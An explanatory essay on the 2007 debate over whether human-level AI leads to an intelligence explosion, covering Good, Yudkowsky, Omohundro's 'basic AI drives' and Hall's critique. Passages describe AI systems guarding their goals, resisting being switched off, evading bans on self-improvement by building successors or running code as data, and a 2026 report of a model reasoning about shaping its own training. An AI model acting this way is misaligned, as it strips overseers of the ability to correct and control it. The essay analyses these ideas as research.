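# Does Artificial General Intelligence Imply an Intelligence Explosion? The Arguments of 2007

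## What AGI and the intelligence explosion meant in 2007

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and carry out roughly the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones, until they far exceed human intelligence. In 2007 a small group of AI researchers, programmers and futurists argued over whether AGI would set one off. No AGI existed to examine, so much of the argument depended on how they defined these terms.

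In 2007, the best-known AI programs each did one thing well. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and Stanford's robot car Stanley had driven itself across a desert. In December 2026, a single general-purpose model can discuss almost any subject, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish a programming job that would take a skilled person a day or more.

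### Narrow AI and AGI

The founders of AI research in the 1950s needed no special term for general intelligence, because they were trying to build a thinking machine. In the 1970s and 1980s the field turned to problems in single domains, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. The computer scientist Pei Wang gave this account at a Shanghai seminar in June 2007. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, described "AI" and "AGI" as "originally the same, but currently different".

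People who still wanted the original goal called the rest of the field "narrow AI". Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran the AI company Novamente, was the most active of them. Goertzel (2007) gave Deep Blue and Stanley as examples of narrow AI, and argued that researchers in the 1960s had expected such programs to be big steps toward a machine that thinks, but the programs had contributed little.

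The term AGI came out of a search for a book title. Around 2002, Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were collecting chapters by people who still aimed at general intelligence. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article, but Goertzel learned of that only later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin thought it rude to call all other AI weak, since Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether computers have minds.

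A new name also helped with the field's long-standing lack of recognition and respect. In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had kept "a very low profile" and had never had a name. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that colleagues tended to treat it like building perpetual motion machines. They replied that well-established physical laws count against perpetual motion, whereas all known science suggests that AGI is possible.

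Goertzel placed AGI between narrow AI and a "totally general" intelligence that existed only in mathematics. Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, two theorists working in Switzerland, had shown that unlimited computing power would make unlimited intelligence possible, but the programs in their proofs would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. An AGI would be more limited, but it could work out how to reach its goals in an unfamiliar setting, much as a person who moves abroad learns the language and customs. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007, in words Wang still quotes, that such a system "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

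These definitions specify how broad an AGI's abilities must be, but not how strong. "Human-level AI" usually means an AGI about as capable as a human, though people in 2007 disagreed about which human. Goertzel disliked the phrase because he thought it set the goal too low and had no clear meaning for a mind unlike ours. An AGI's level of ability matters because an intelligence explosion requires a machine that is good at designing AI, and a machine could count as an AGI but be poor at that.

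### Good's argument of 1965

The explosion hypothesis is decades older than the term AGI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and wrote them up as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there "would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

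Popular versions often end there, as did runamock's (2007) notice on the technology site Slashdot, *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*. Good's full sentence, which the blog flyingpenguin prints in *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good's argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, and a machine that only matches an ordinary engineer does not qualify. Anyone arguing that human-level AI leads to an explosion must therefore first explain how the machine becomes ultraintelligent. Good also moves from saying that an ultraintelligent machine "could design" better machines to saying that there "would then unquestionably be" an explosion, without giving a reason the machine would design them, an estimate of how much better each new design would be, or a rate. Good thought it "more probable than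 not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from the paper. None was built, which counts against Good as a forecaster but does not affect the reasoning about design.

By 2007 the discussion had largely moved from machines that design successors to machines that improve themselves. Self-improvement is recursive when a system also gets better at improving itself, because it changes whatever does the learning, so that the next round of changes comes faster or goes further. Pennachin and Goertzel expected any AGI to become better at new kinds of problem with experience, as a student does, but this ordinary learning is not recursive self-improvement. A seed AI is a system designed from the start to improve itself recursively, by understanding and rewriting its own program. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, one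 of the designs in the Goertzel and Pennachin book, was a theoretical example that would alter its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Most people outside the field met these ideas under the word "singularity", which had lacked a fixed meaning for years. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made it popular, and his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes superhuman intelligence as "the essence" of the singularity. The same essay credits an earlier use to the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have meant only the accelerating pace of ordinary progress.

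The disagreement continued in July 2001 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit, wrote there that the singularity occurs as soon as any greater-than-human intelligence exists. Westrup (2001) replied, "By who's definition?" Westrup agreed that a mind able to substantially improve its own intelligence would count, however long each cycle of improvement took, but was also open to broader definitions. Westrup thought any self-sustaining feedback loop acting on human knowledge or intelligence would lead to a singularity, even one that ran through a large group of humans joined into a single mind.

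Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than past experience leads us to expect. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
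| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will be weirder than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. Once technology makes minds smarter than any human's, the loop closes and feeds itself. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent rapidly reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

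The core claims are compatible. Someone can believe that change is speeding up, that smarter minds will make the future strange, and that such minds will work on making themselves smarter. But the strong claims contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The event horizon school holds that this is impossible because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. The explosion school objects that human brains, running at the speed of neurons, have done the designing so far, and that once machines do it, progress will run on the timescale of transistors and the old curve will no longer apply.

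The event horizon and the explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Predicting a rapid climb to superintelligence means predicting what smarter-than-human minds will do, and under the strong event-horizon view, nobody can do that. Advocates have sometimes drawn on both ideas. Good expected an explosion but declined to guess what principles the later machines would use.

These distinctions affect which objections apply. At the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco that September, Google's research director Peter Norvig pointed out that world economic output had grown 1.6 percent a year over the past century, with no sign of acceleration. Kurzweil answered that his projections mostly concerned information technology, according to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Norvig's figure is a problem for a general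 theory of accelerating change, but it has little bearing on the intelligence explosion. Humans did all the designing during that century, so the figure cannot show what happens when the designers themselves improve.

### Where the argument took place

Much of the discussion happened by email. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on the SL4 list to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", a grade for the most startling ideas about future technology. Yudkowsky had started the list as an offshoot of the Extropians list. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, one early member remembers AGI as the big topic among many wild ones. A separate list, called AGI, drew people from Goertzel's circle who were trying to build AGI systems.

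Goertzel and Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, brought researchers and futurists together at an AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. Wang puts the attendance at around 40. University and industry researchers such as Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM attended, as did outspoken futurists, including Yudkowsky. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two groups was. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many of the academics had been hiding AGI ambitions and even research projects for fear of their reputations. He was describing his own event, however, and in early 2007 he gave a less flattering estimate that, out of 2,000 people at a mainstream AI conference, perhaps 50 wanted to talk about human-level general intelligence.

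The discussion was published in two books. The Goertzel and Pennachin collection went on sale at the end of November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. It ranges from chapters by practical system builders such as Peter Voss to Schmidhuber's work on self-improving programs and a long chapter by Yudkowsky. The workshop's proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Wang (2007), followed.

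The Singularity Institute held a public event, the Singularity Summit, on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", and tickets were kept to $50 to draw a large audience. The press release that Emerson (2007) sent to SL4 listed 17 speakers, including Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Voss, Norvig, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, the engineer and writer J. Storrs Hall, and Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist working on the theory of self-improving systems. Bailey, who covered the event for the magazine *Reason*, counted about 600 people in the hall, while Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put the number at about 1,000.

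### Four claims

Speakers and writers in these places often ran four claims together:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI is near.
3. AGI leads to an intelligence explosion.
4. The explosion is fast.

Some of the blurring came from the definitions. The preface to the Goertzel and Pennachin book distinguishes AGI work by its focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term", which makes nearness part of the field's description. The publisher's summary of the book lists "self-improving" among the properties of general intelligence, next to "autonomous" and "commonsensical". AI Impacts' later *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines an intelligence explosion as an event in which an AI "rapidly" goes from modest to superhuman ability, which rules out a slow explosion. A reader who accepts all three wordings has accepted most of the case without argument.

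Someone could expect an intelligence explosion without knowing when it would happen or how fast it would be. The Singularity Institute expected one and stated that it did not know exactly when it would occur. Participants discussed speed in terms of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts minutes to months, while a soft takeoff lasts years or decades, perhaps because, as Alignment Forum's *AI Takeoff* suggests, the machine needs feedback from the real world, which takes time to arrive.

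The people in this argument hardly disagreed about whether AGI was possible. Wang reported in the Shanghai talk that most AI researchers thought it was. Opinions on how soon it would arrive ranged from Voss's "less than 10 years" to agnosticism. The dispute over self-improvement concerned the remaining two claims, that an explosion would follow and that it would be fast.

Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, shows that a person can believe AGI is possible and near without expecting an intelligence explosion. After turning to brain science, he developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a technology modelled on the neocortex, which Wang included among the active AGI projects of 2007. It was meant to produce machines that "approach or exceed human level performance for many cognitive tasks". *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reports that Hawkins told an audience "We're going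 to finish this off in less than five years". Yet he has disputed the singularity and the runaway that is supposed to produce it. These positions are consistent, because a machine that learned the way the cortex does might match a person in every ability and still need years of experience in each subject it took up, including AI research.

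## The argument from human-level AI to runaway self-improvement

Most people who expected an explosion in 2007 started from a human-level AI, not from Good's ultraintelligent machine, so they needed extra steps to reach his conclusion. Their papers and talks rely on six premises:

1. A human-level AI can do AI research.
2. Because it is software, it has advantages that human researchers lack.
3. It will improve itself, or people will make it do so.
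4. A better design than its own is within its reach.
5. Each improvement makes enough further improvement possible to keep the process going.
6. The cycle of improvement runs fast.

Conclusion: machine intelligence will go far beyond the human level soon after human-level AI arrives.

The effect of a false premise depends on which one it is. If premise 5 is false, the machine improves for a while and then levels off. If only premise 6 is false, the explosion still happens but may take decades, so the conclusion loses the word "soon." If premise 2 is false, a human-level AI is one more AI researcher in a field that already has thousands, and one more researcher is not enough to set off an explosion.

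### What "human-level" already includes

Premise 1 is true by definition if "human-level" means "as capable as a competent AI researcher". If it means "as capable as an average adult", the premise needs an argument, because most adults cannot do AI research. Sotala's *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (October 2007) defines a human-level intelligence as a mind that can learn and do roughly what humans can. He pointed out that a calculator is already superhuman at multiplication, but no manager would hire one to train as an accountant. His definition, like the definitions of AGI, leaves open whose abilities the machine must match.

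*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) offers an argument that does not depend on the definition. The chapter circulated as a preprint for several years before appearing in the Goertzel and Pennachin book. Suppose people build an AI and keep improving it until it is about as intelligent as they are. By then, humans have already improved its source code many times. Yudkowsky called it "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that an equally intelligent machine could never learn to do the same.

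This makes premise 1 plausible and somewhat supports premise 4, since the machine should be able to repeat what its builders did. But the builders may have used up their good ideas in getting that far, in which case a machine that only matched them would not produce a better design. The definition doesn't support the premises about motive, returns and speed. Yudkowsky himself was still treating the returns as a set of open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

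### The advantages of being software

An AI is software by definition, but that is not necessarily an advantage. Yudkowsky began by conceding that the brain had about a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel and far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of 2002. He also conceded that evolution had put more design work into the brain's lower levels than a team of programmers could hope to match. He warned that the strengths of ordinary programs might not carry over to a real AI, which he thought was no more like a computer program than a person is like a cell.

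Hardware was the simplest advantage on Yudkowsky's list. The human brain can't grow beyond a certain size and loses neurons with age, whereas an AI project can buy more computers. A project with an impressive result might attract enough money to give its AI hundreds of times as much computing power. He cited an estimate that our ancestors' prefrontal cortex grew sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

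The comparison shows how quickly hardware can grow, but not how much intelligence the extra hardware adds. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware. Sotala added that as systems grow, they often use a larger share of their resources to coordinate their parts, so five times the processors might not give five times the performance.

More hardware can also make a mind faster. Yudkowsky used a figure of at most about 200 firings a second for neurons, while a computer chip can carry out billions of steps a second, one after another. An AI would have to use much of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel processing. In the 2002 chapter he therefore said that simple, routine thinking might run orders of magnitude faster than a human's, but said only that a large speed-up was possible for the AI's full intelligence.

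In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that physics would allow a brain that computes a million times as fast as ours. Such a brain would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in under nine hours. His reasons were partly that signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about half a millionth of the speed of light, and that a synapse uses over a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for a single elementary operation.

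The energy comparison is still disputed. The blogger jacob_cannell objected that a synapse does much more than flip a switch, and that any computer uses most of its energy to move signals. In reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* defends the view that there is plenty of room for improvement.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that comparing neuron firing rates with chip clock speeds also exaggerates the speed of real AI systems. A chip that ticks two billion times a second is ten million times as fast as a neuron firing 200 times a second. If the chip needs a thousand ticks to do the work of one firing, it is only ten thousand times as fast. A current language model must also pass its data through many layers of calculation, mostly in sequence, to produce each word.

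The argument does not require a millionfold speedup, because a researcher who thought a hundred times as fast as a human would do a century's thinking in a year. A more serious limitation is that speed multiplies only the abilities a mind already has. In 1993, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand subjective years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A human-level AI is in a better position than the dog because it can already do research, but it might be unable to solve a problem entirely beyond human researchers, however fast it ran.

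Copying is the advantage that has held up best. Educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Sotala pointed out that an AI could copy itself onto any computer to which it had access. The copy would arrive fully trained and need only the hardware to run on. In 2026 developers routinely run many copies of one model at once, often as a team working on a single job. Identical copies may well share blind spots, so a thousand of them are probably worth less than a thousand different researchers of equal ability.

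Yudkowsky thought that AIs could go further and combine their minds. People share what they know through speech and writing, a slow process that loses a lot. Advanced AIs might pass each other memories and skills directly, in the form their minds store them. It might even make sense to merge all the available hardware into one large mind. He argued that humans work in groups because nobody can build one big human. One person has "a tremendous advantage relative to six chimpanzees", while six people have a fair advantage over one person.

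Sotala made this conditional on the memories being in an easily transferable format. Today's systems only partly meet that condition. Anyone with the files can copy a whole neural network in minutes, but nobody has a general method for moving a single skill from one network to another with a different training history. Separate copies of a model mostly share what they learn by writing it down, as people do.

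The remaining advantage is that an AI could directly access its own code. People can think about their thoughts but cannot inspect or adjust individual neurons. Yudkowsky joked that if we could edit ourselves, we would enjoy the treadmill and have a volume control for boredom when doing our taxes. He also thought humans were badly suited to programming, which he compared to painting without a visual cortex. An AI could have a built-in sense for code, as we have for sights and sounds, and might then outperform human programmers while still well below them in general intelligence. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already did something similar on a small scale. They could, without being clever, do far more work on low-level details than any person would.

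Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gave figures on how poorly humans program. By a standard estimating formula, a program of one million lines would take about 5,600 months of work, or roughly nine lines per programmer per day. He also described a 30-line piece of code from one of his own projects that fifteen researchers and graduate students had looked over during about six months before someone found its error. He concluded that people should not be writing software at all.

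Yudkowsky and Omohundro were largely right about programming ability. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, although it learned to program mainly by training on human-written code, not through a purpose-built sense for code.

The 2007 arguments were less accurate about what self-editing would involve. Sotala imagined a digital mind built from modules, any of which it could rewrite from scratch. His example of an early step toward this was Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. In a modern AI, ordinary source code is a small part of the system, and nearly all of the ability lies in billions of numbers set by training. Neither researchers nor the models can yet read those numbers well enough to rewrite a module. When an AI helps improve AI in 2026, it mostly does what a human researcher does, such as writing training code, preparing data and running experiments.

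Together, these advantages partly explain how a human-level machine could lead to an ultraintelligent one, a step Good left unexplained. Ten thousand fast, tireless copies of one good researcher could outproduce any human research group, even if no single copy were cleverer than a human. Whether that would count as ultraintelligence in Good's sense depends on whether AI research mainly needs more work of the present kind or deeper insight.

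Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion, that AI would not stay at the human level for long. Humans are merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, and he argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if every route to further progress were blocked at exactly that point. This is a good reason to doubt that progress must stop at the human level, but it doesn't show how hard further progress would be.

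### Why a goal-seeking system would improve itself

A machine could have all these advantages without using them to improve itself. In his chapter, Yudkowsky gives little reason to think it would, except that the designers of a seed AI would intend it to. Omohundro tried to show that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to improve itself, largely regardless of its designers' intentions. He knew of at least five groups working on self-improving software, including his own company, Self-Aware Systems, but acknowledged that no complete self-improving system existed.

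Omohundro presented the case at the Singularity Summit on 9 September 2007 and again at Stanford on 24 October. Its starting point is the account of rational choice that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s and that later theorists extended. A rational agent in this sense has two separate parts. One is a utility function, U, which gives every possible future a number for how much the agent prefers it. The other is a set of probabilities, P, which express its beliefs about what will happen. For each action *a* open to it, the agent works out the expected utility:

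EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

The sum is over every possible future *s*, and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of that future if the agent takes action *a*. The agent takes the action with the highest total, observes what happens and updates its beliefs. When Omohundro said that an AI "wants" something, he meant only that this procedure would select it, without implying anything about feelings.

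The argument for self-improvement then runs as follows:

1. An AI has goals, and it chooses the actions that it expects to serve them best.
2. Changing itself is one of the actions open to it.
3. A change that makes it more capable will make all its later actions more effective.
4. Self-improvement therefore has a high expected utility, whatever the goal happens to be.
5. So the AI will improve itself, unless doing so costs too much or conflicts with its goals.

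A chess program whose only goal is to win as many games as possible may win more by improving itself first, even if nobody gave it the goal of self-improvement. If it wins 60 percent of its games and has time to play 1,000 more, it will win about 600. If it instead uses the time of 100 games to rewrite itself and then wins 80 percent of the remaining 900, it will win about 720.

With time for only 200 games, the same upgrade would be a mistake, because it would lower the program's expected wins from 120 to 80. Omohundro accepted this kind of limit. In the Stanford talk he considered a system that thinks about how to think, then about how to think about that, and so on. He answered that the regress stops because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more preparation. By the same reasoning, an AI stops improving itself once the next improvement isn't worth the resources it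 would take. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on premise 5, because an AI has a motive to improve itself only while the returns are high enough.

Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. An AI might obey the letter of such a ban but still get around it by building a separate system with the better design, hiring someone else to act for it, or running improved code as data inside its existing program, which would leave its own source code unchanged.

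*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) begins its list with the drives to model oneself and to improve oneself. Omohundro had posted a version of the paper in November 2007. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) groups them into efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. Efficiency is the closest to self-improvement in the ordinary sense. An efficient system shifts memory, processing time and hardware among its parts until a little more of any resource would help every part equally. Omohundro expected such systems to find optimisations too complicated for any human programmer to bother with. The drive to acquire resources would lead a system to add hardware, which is also the first of Yudkowsky's advantages.

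Omohundro expected most AI systems to improve everything about themselves except their utility functions, which they would guard closely. If a system's utility function changed, its future self would work towards things that its present self does not value.

### The assumption of rationality

All this applies to systems that behave at least roughly like rational economic agents. Omohundro knew that the AI programs of 2007 were a mixture of neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers, few of which resembled such agents. He argued that self-improvement would eventually make them rational, because irrational preferences waste resources.

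Omohundro's example was a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. An agent with similar flaws in how it handles probabilities would accept a set of bets that it is certain to lose overall. Omohundro called such flaws vulnerabilities, and he relied on a theorem that an agent with none of them must behave as if it maximises expected utility. Evolution removes a vulnerability only after it has caused harm. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper, day after day, for a month. A self-improving system could look for its vulnerabilities and remove them before they cause harm.

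The reasoning is close to circular, since the AI improves itself because it is rational and becomes rational by improving itself. The argument can avoid this by assuming only that the system has enough foresight to see that a particular upgrade would help it. It could become more consistent later. Even this assumes that the system considers upgrading itself, which an ordinary chess program does not, because it chooses only among legal chess moves. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems group at Utrecht University, treats Omohundro's paper as a claim about the kinds of AI that already exist. The paper's abstract limits the claim to "sufficiently advanced AI systems", although Omohundro's discussion of chess programs that resist being switched off invited the broader reading.

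Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) assessed the argument in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Sotala had defended the intelligence explosion in 2007. They separated a weak claim, that an AI of almost any design could develop these drives, from a strong claim, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain, but argued that the strong claim rests on hidden assumptions, mainly that becoming fully rational is worth the effort.

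They gave several reasons why it might not be. Calculating the expected utility of every possible action takes too much computation, so a real system can only approximate the ideal and gets only part of the benefit. An agent that could be exploited in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties they do not need, but few of them lose money to the same trick again and again. Groups of agents may also agree to forgo strict rationality to get along. The pressure is strongest where competitors actively look for weaknesses to exploit.

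Armstrong and his co-authors' most interesting objection is that an agent might lose things it values by becoming rational. A system that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An AI with looser and more varied values might see this danger and decide not to become such a system, especially if it did not understand itself well. The objection also applies to self-improvement in general. On Omohundro's own account, an AI that cannot predict how an upgrade will affect its goals has a reason to leave itself as it is. Present-day AI systems would be in that position because they cannot read their own networks.

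The criticism weakens Omohundro's claim about "any AI" more than it weakens premise 3. Armstrong and colleagues thought his model could still be a useful simplification, like supply and demand curves in economics, even though real cases depart from it. An explosion also does not require every AI to seek improvement, since one capable system that does might be enough if nothing stops it.

### Developers as the source of the motive

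Premise 3 has a second half, that people will make the machine improve itself, and this half needs no theory of what machines want. Yudkowsky had expected people to remain in charge of the process for a long time. He described four stages in the division of labour:

- At first the AI is no more help than an ordinary compiler.
- Next it makes small improvements to a few of its own parts.
- Then it takes over a significant share of the work, while overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
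- Finally it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers do, but they are better at it or have more time.

His list omits the next stage, in which the AI contributes as much as the humans, because he thought the subject was taboo in the field.

The leading AI companies of 2026 have reached at least the third stage. AI writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research.

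Sotala had anticipated the commercial pressure behind this, though he was writing about AI advisers in general. If one of two competing companies waits for humans to approve every step, the other can move faster by letting its AI act alone. Similarly, a company that automates more of its AI research can expect to get the next model sooner.

So the evidence of 2026 supports premise 3, though for a different reason from the one Omohundro gave. This affects the rest of the argument, because a motive that comes from developers disappears if they change their minds or a government stops them, whereas Omohundro's drives would persist against the developers' wishes. Human decisions also remain part of the cycle, which may slow it down. And the process is closer to Good's original picture of machines designing other machines than to a seed AI rewriting its own program.

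Developers train a language model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model that understood this could choose its answers based on how training would change it. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

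This partly resembles the goal-guarding that Omohundro predicted, although GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it attributed to its developers. It also makes one of his assumptions more realistic, since the model reasoned about how its actions would affect later models. But it is not evidence that the model was trying to become more capable, which is the drive premise 3 would need if developers stopped supplying the motive.

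## The objection that humans are intelligent and do not improve themselves

Premise 1, that a human-level AI can do AI research, helps the argument only if that research produces more intelligent machines. One objection is that the general intelligences we already know have never made themselves smarter in this way:

1. Humans are general intelligences.
2. Human intelligence shows no runaway growth.
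3. Therefore general intelligence alone does not produce runaway growth.

The reasoning is valid, and hardly anyone disputes step 2 as a statement about individuals. A gifted adult does not become twice as gifted every few years. But the conclusion leaves open what would happen if a mind had both general intelligence and something humans lack, such as access to its own code.

### The bootstrap fallacy

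J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) set out the case against self-improving machines at length before rejecting it. Hall began with an estimate by Alan Turing, who guessed in 1950 that sixty people programming at his own pace could write an intelligent program in fifty years. That is 3,000 years of work, so Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. Raising a child takes some fraction of an adult's time for 20 years, which is less than one percent of the 3,000 years.

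By 2007 researchers had been trying for half a century to build a program that could learn and improve itself indefinitely, and every attempt had stalled at a low level. Critics called the belief that such a program is possible the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepted that many programs had stopped improving and that the evidence so far favoured the critics, but he asked whether every possible program must stop too.

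Hall used "universality" for a level of learning ability at which a system can keep improving itself without limit. This is a higher standard than human-level intelligence. Suppose people build an AI exactly as intelligent as they are. That AI could build another at the same level, and so on forever, without any of them being smarter than the first.

The critics' first argument is that crows, parrots, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but there is a limit to the concepts each species can form. Hall remarked that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Humans may have a limit too. Children learn language in well-defined phases, after which adults are left with a fairly fixed understanding of the world. Since no known mind has an unlimited ability to learn, anyone who believes in such an ability has to show how it would work.

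This argument assigns the burden of proof reasonably, but it is weak evidence that universality is impossible. If there is a threshold for universality, animals below it would look exactly as they do. An observer who had seen only chimpanzees could have used the same reasoning to conclude that no animal could develop physics.

The argument from experience relies on the history of AI. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics to study. Three years later John McCarthy, one of the conference's organisers, proposed a program called the Advice Taker. It led to a great deal of work on logic and planning but never learned in the general way he had wanted. According to Hall, later programs that learned from experience did so only within an area their designers had fixed in advance, while general programs "learned" only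 when somebody programmed them.

Automatic programming, in which a program writes other programs, looked like the most direct route to self-improvement. The field was busy for AI's first 25 years and, as Hall correctly said, had nearly disappeared by 2007, though its failure was temporary.

### The argument from inductive bias

The third, more theoretical argument is that any learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn, and that a universal learner is impossible. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it brings to its data. Strong assumptions let it learn quickly from few examples, but only where they are correct, and they make it more likely to settle on a mediocre solution that no small change would improve.

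François Chollet, the creator of a widely used programming library for neural networks, made a related argument in 2017. It rested on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), MIRI being the later name of the Singularity Institute. His example was a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip this probability of landing heads:

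P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 151/227 chance, or about 67 percent, that the next flip will be heads. Another rule always gives 73 percent. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, this fixed rule is correct from the first flip, but Laplace's rule does nearly as well after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads only 7 percent of the time, Laplace's rule adapts, unlike the fixed rule. A person is more general still and would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, a pattern Laplace's rule does not capture.

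So a more general learner may start more slowly, but in a world full of regular patterns the delay can be small. Hall made a similar point using Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to ever better approximations, and therefore no fixed level at which learning must stop.

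Neither reply shows that the approximations are practical. The bias argument still holds as a point about resources, because a more general learner may need much more data and computing power. But it now looks weak as a proof that useful learners must be narrow, because today's language models learn programming, law and chemistry with the same method, though they need far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

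### AM, a program that ran out of ideas

Hall reported that people who spoke of the bootstrap fallacy most often mentioned two programs by Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko. He found this ironic because these programs had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted.

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, completed in 1976. According to Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, AM started with 115 basic concepts, mainly from set theory. Each concept was a record with 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. AM also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to generalise any concept that had very few examples.

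AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and ranked them by the strength of those reasons. It took the top task and applied the relevant heuristics, which could fill in a slot, create a new concept or add more tasks to the list. Then it went on to the next task.

In one run AM had just defined the divisors of a number, and a heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases. AM searched for numbers with very few divisors:

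- It found no numbers with zero divisors, and only the number 1 with one.
- It found 24 numbers with two divisors, including 13.
- It found 11 numbers with three divisors, including 49, and all of them were perfect squares.

AM then took the square roots of the numbers in the last group and found that each root had exactly two divisors. It raised its interest rating for all the concepts involved. The user then renamed "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

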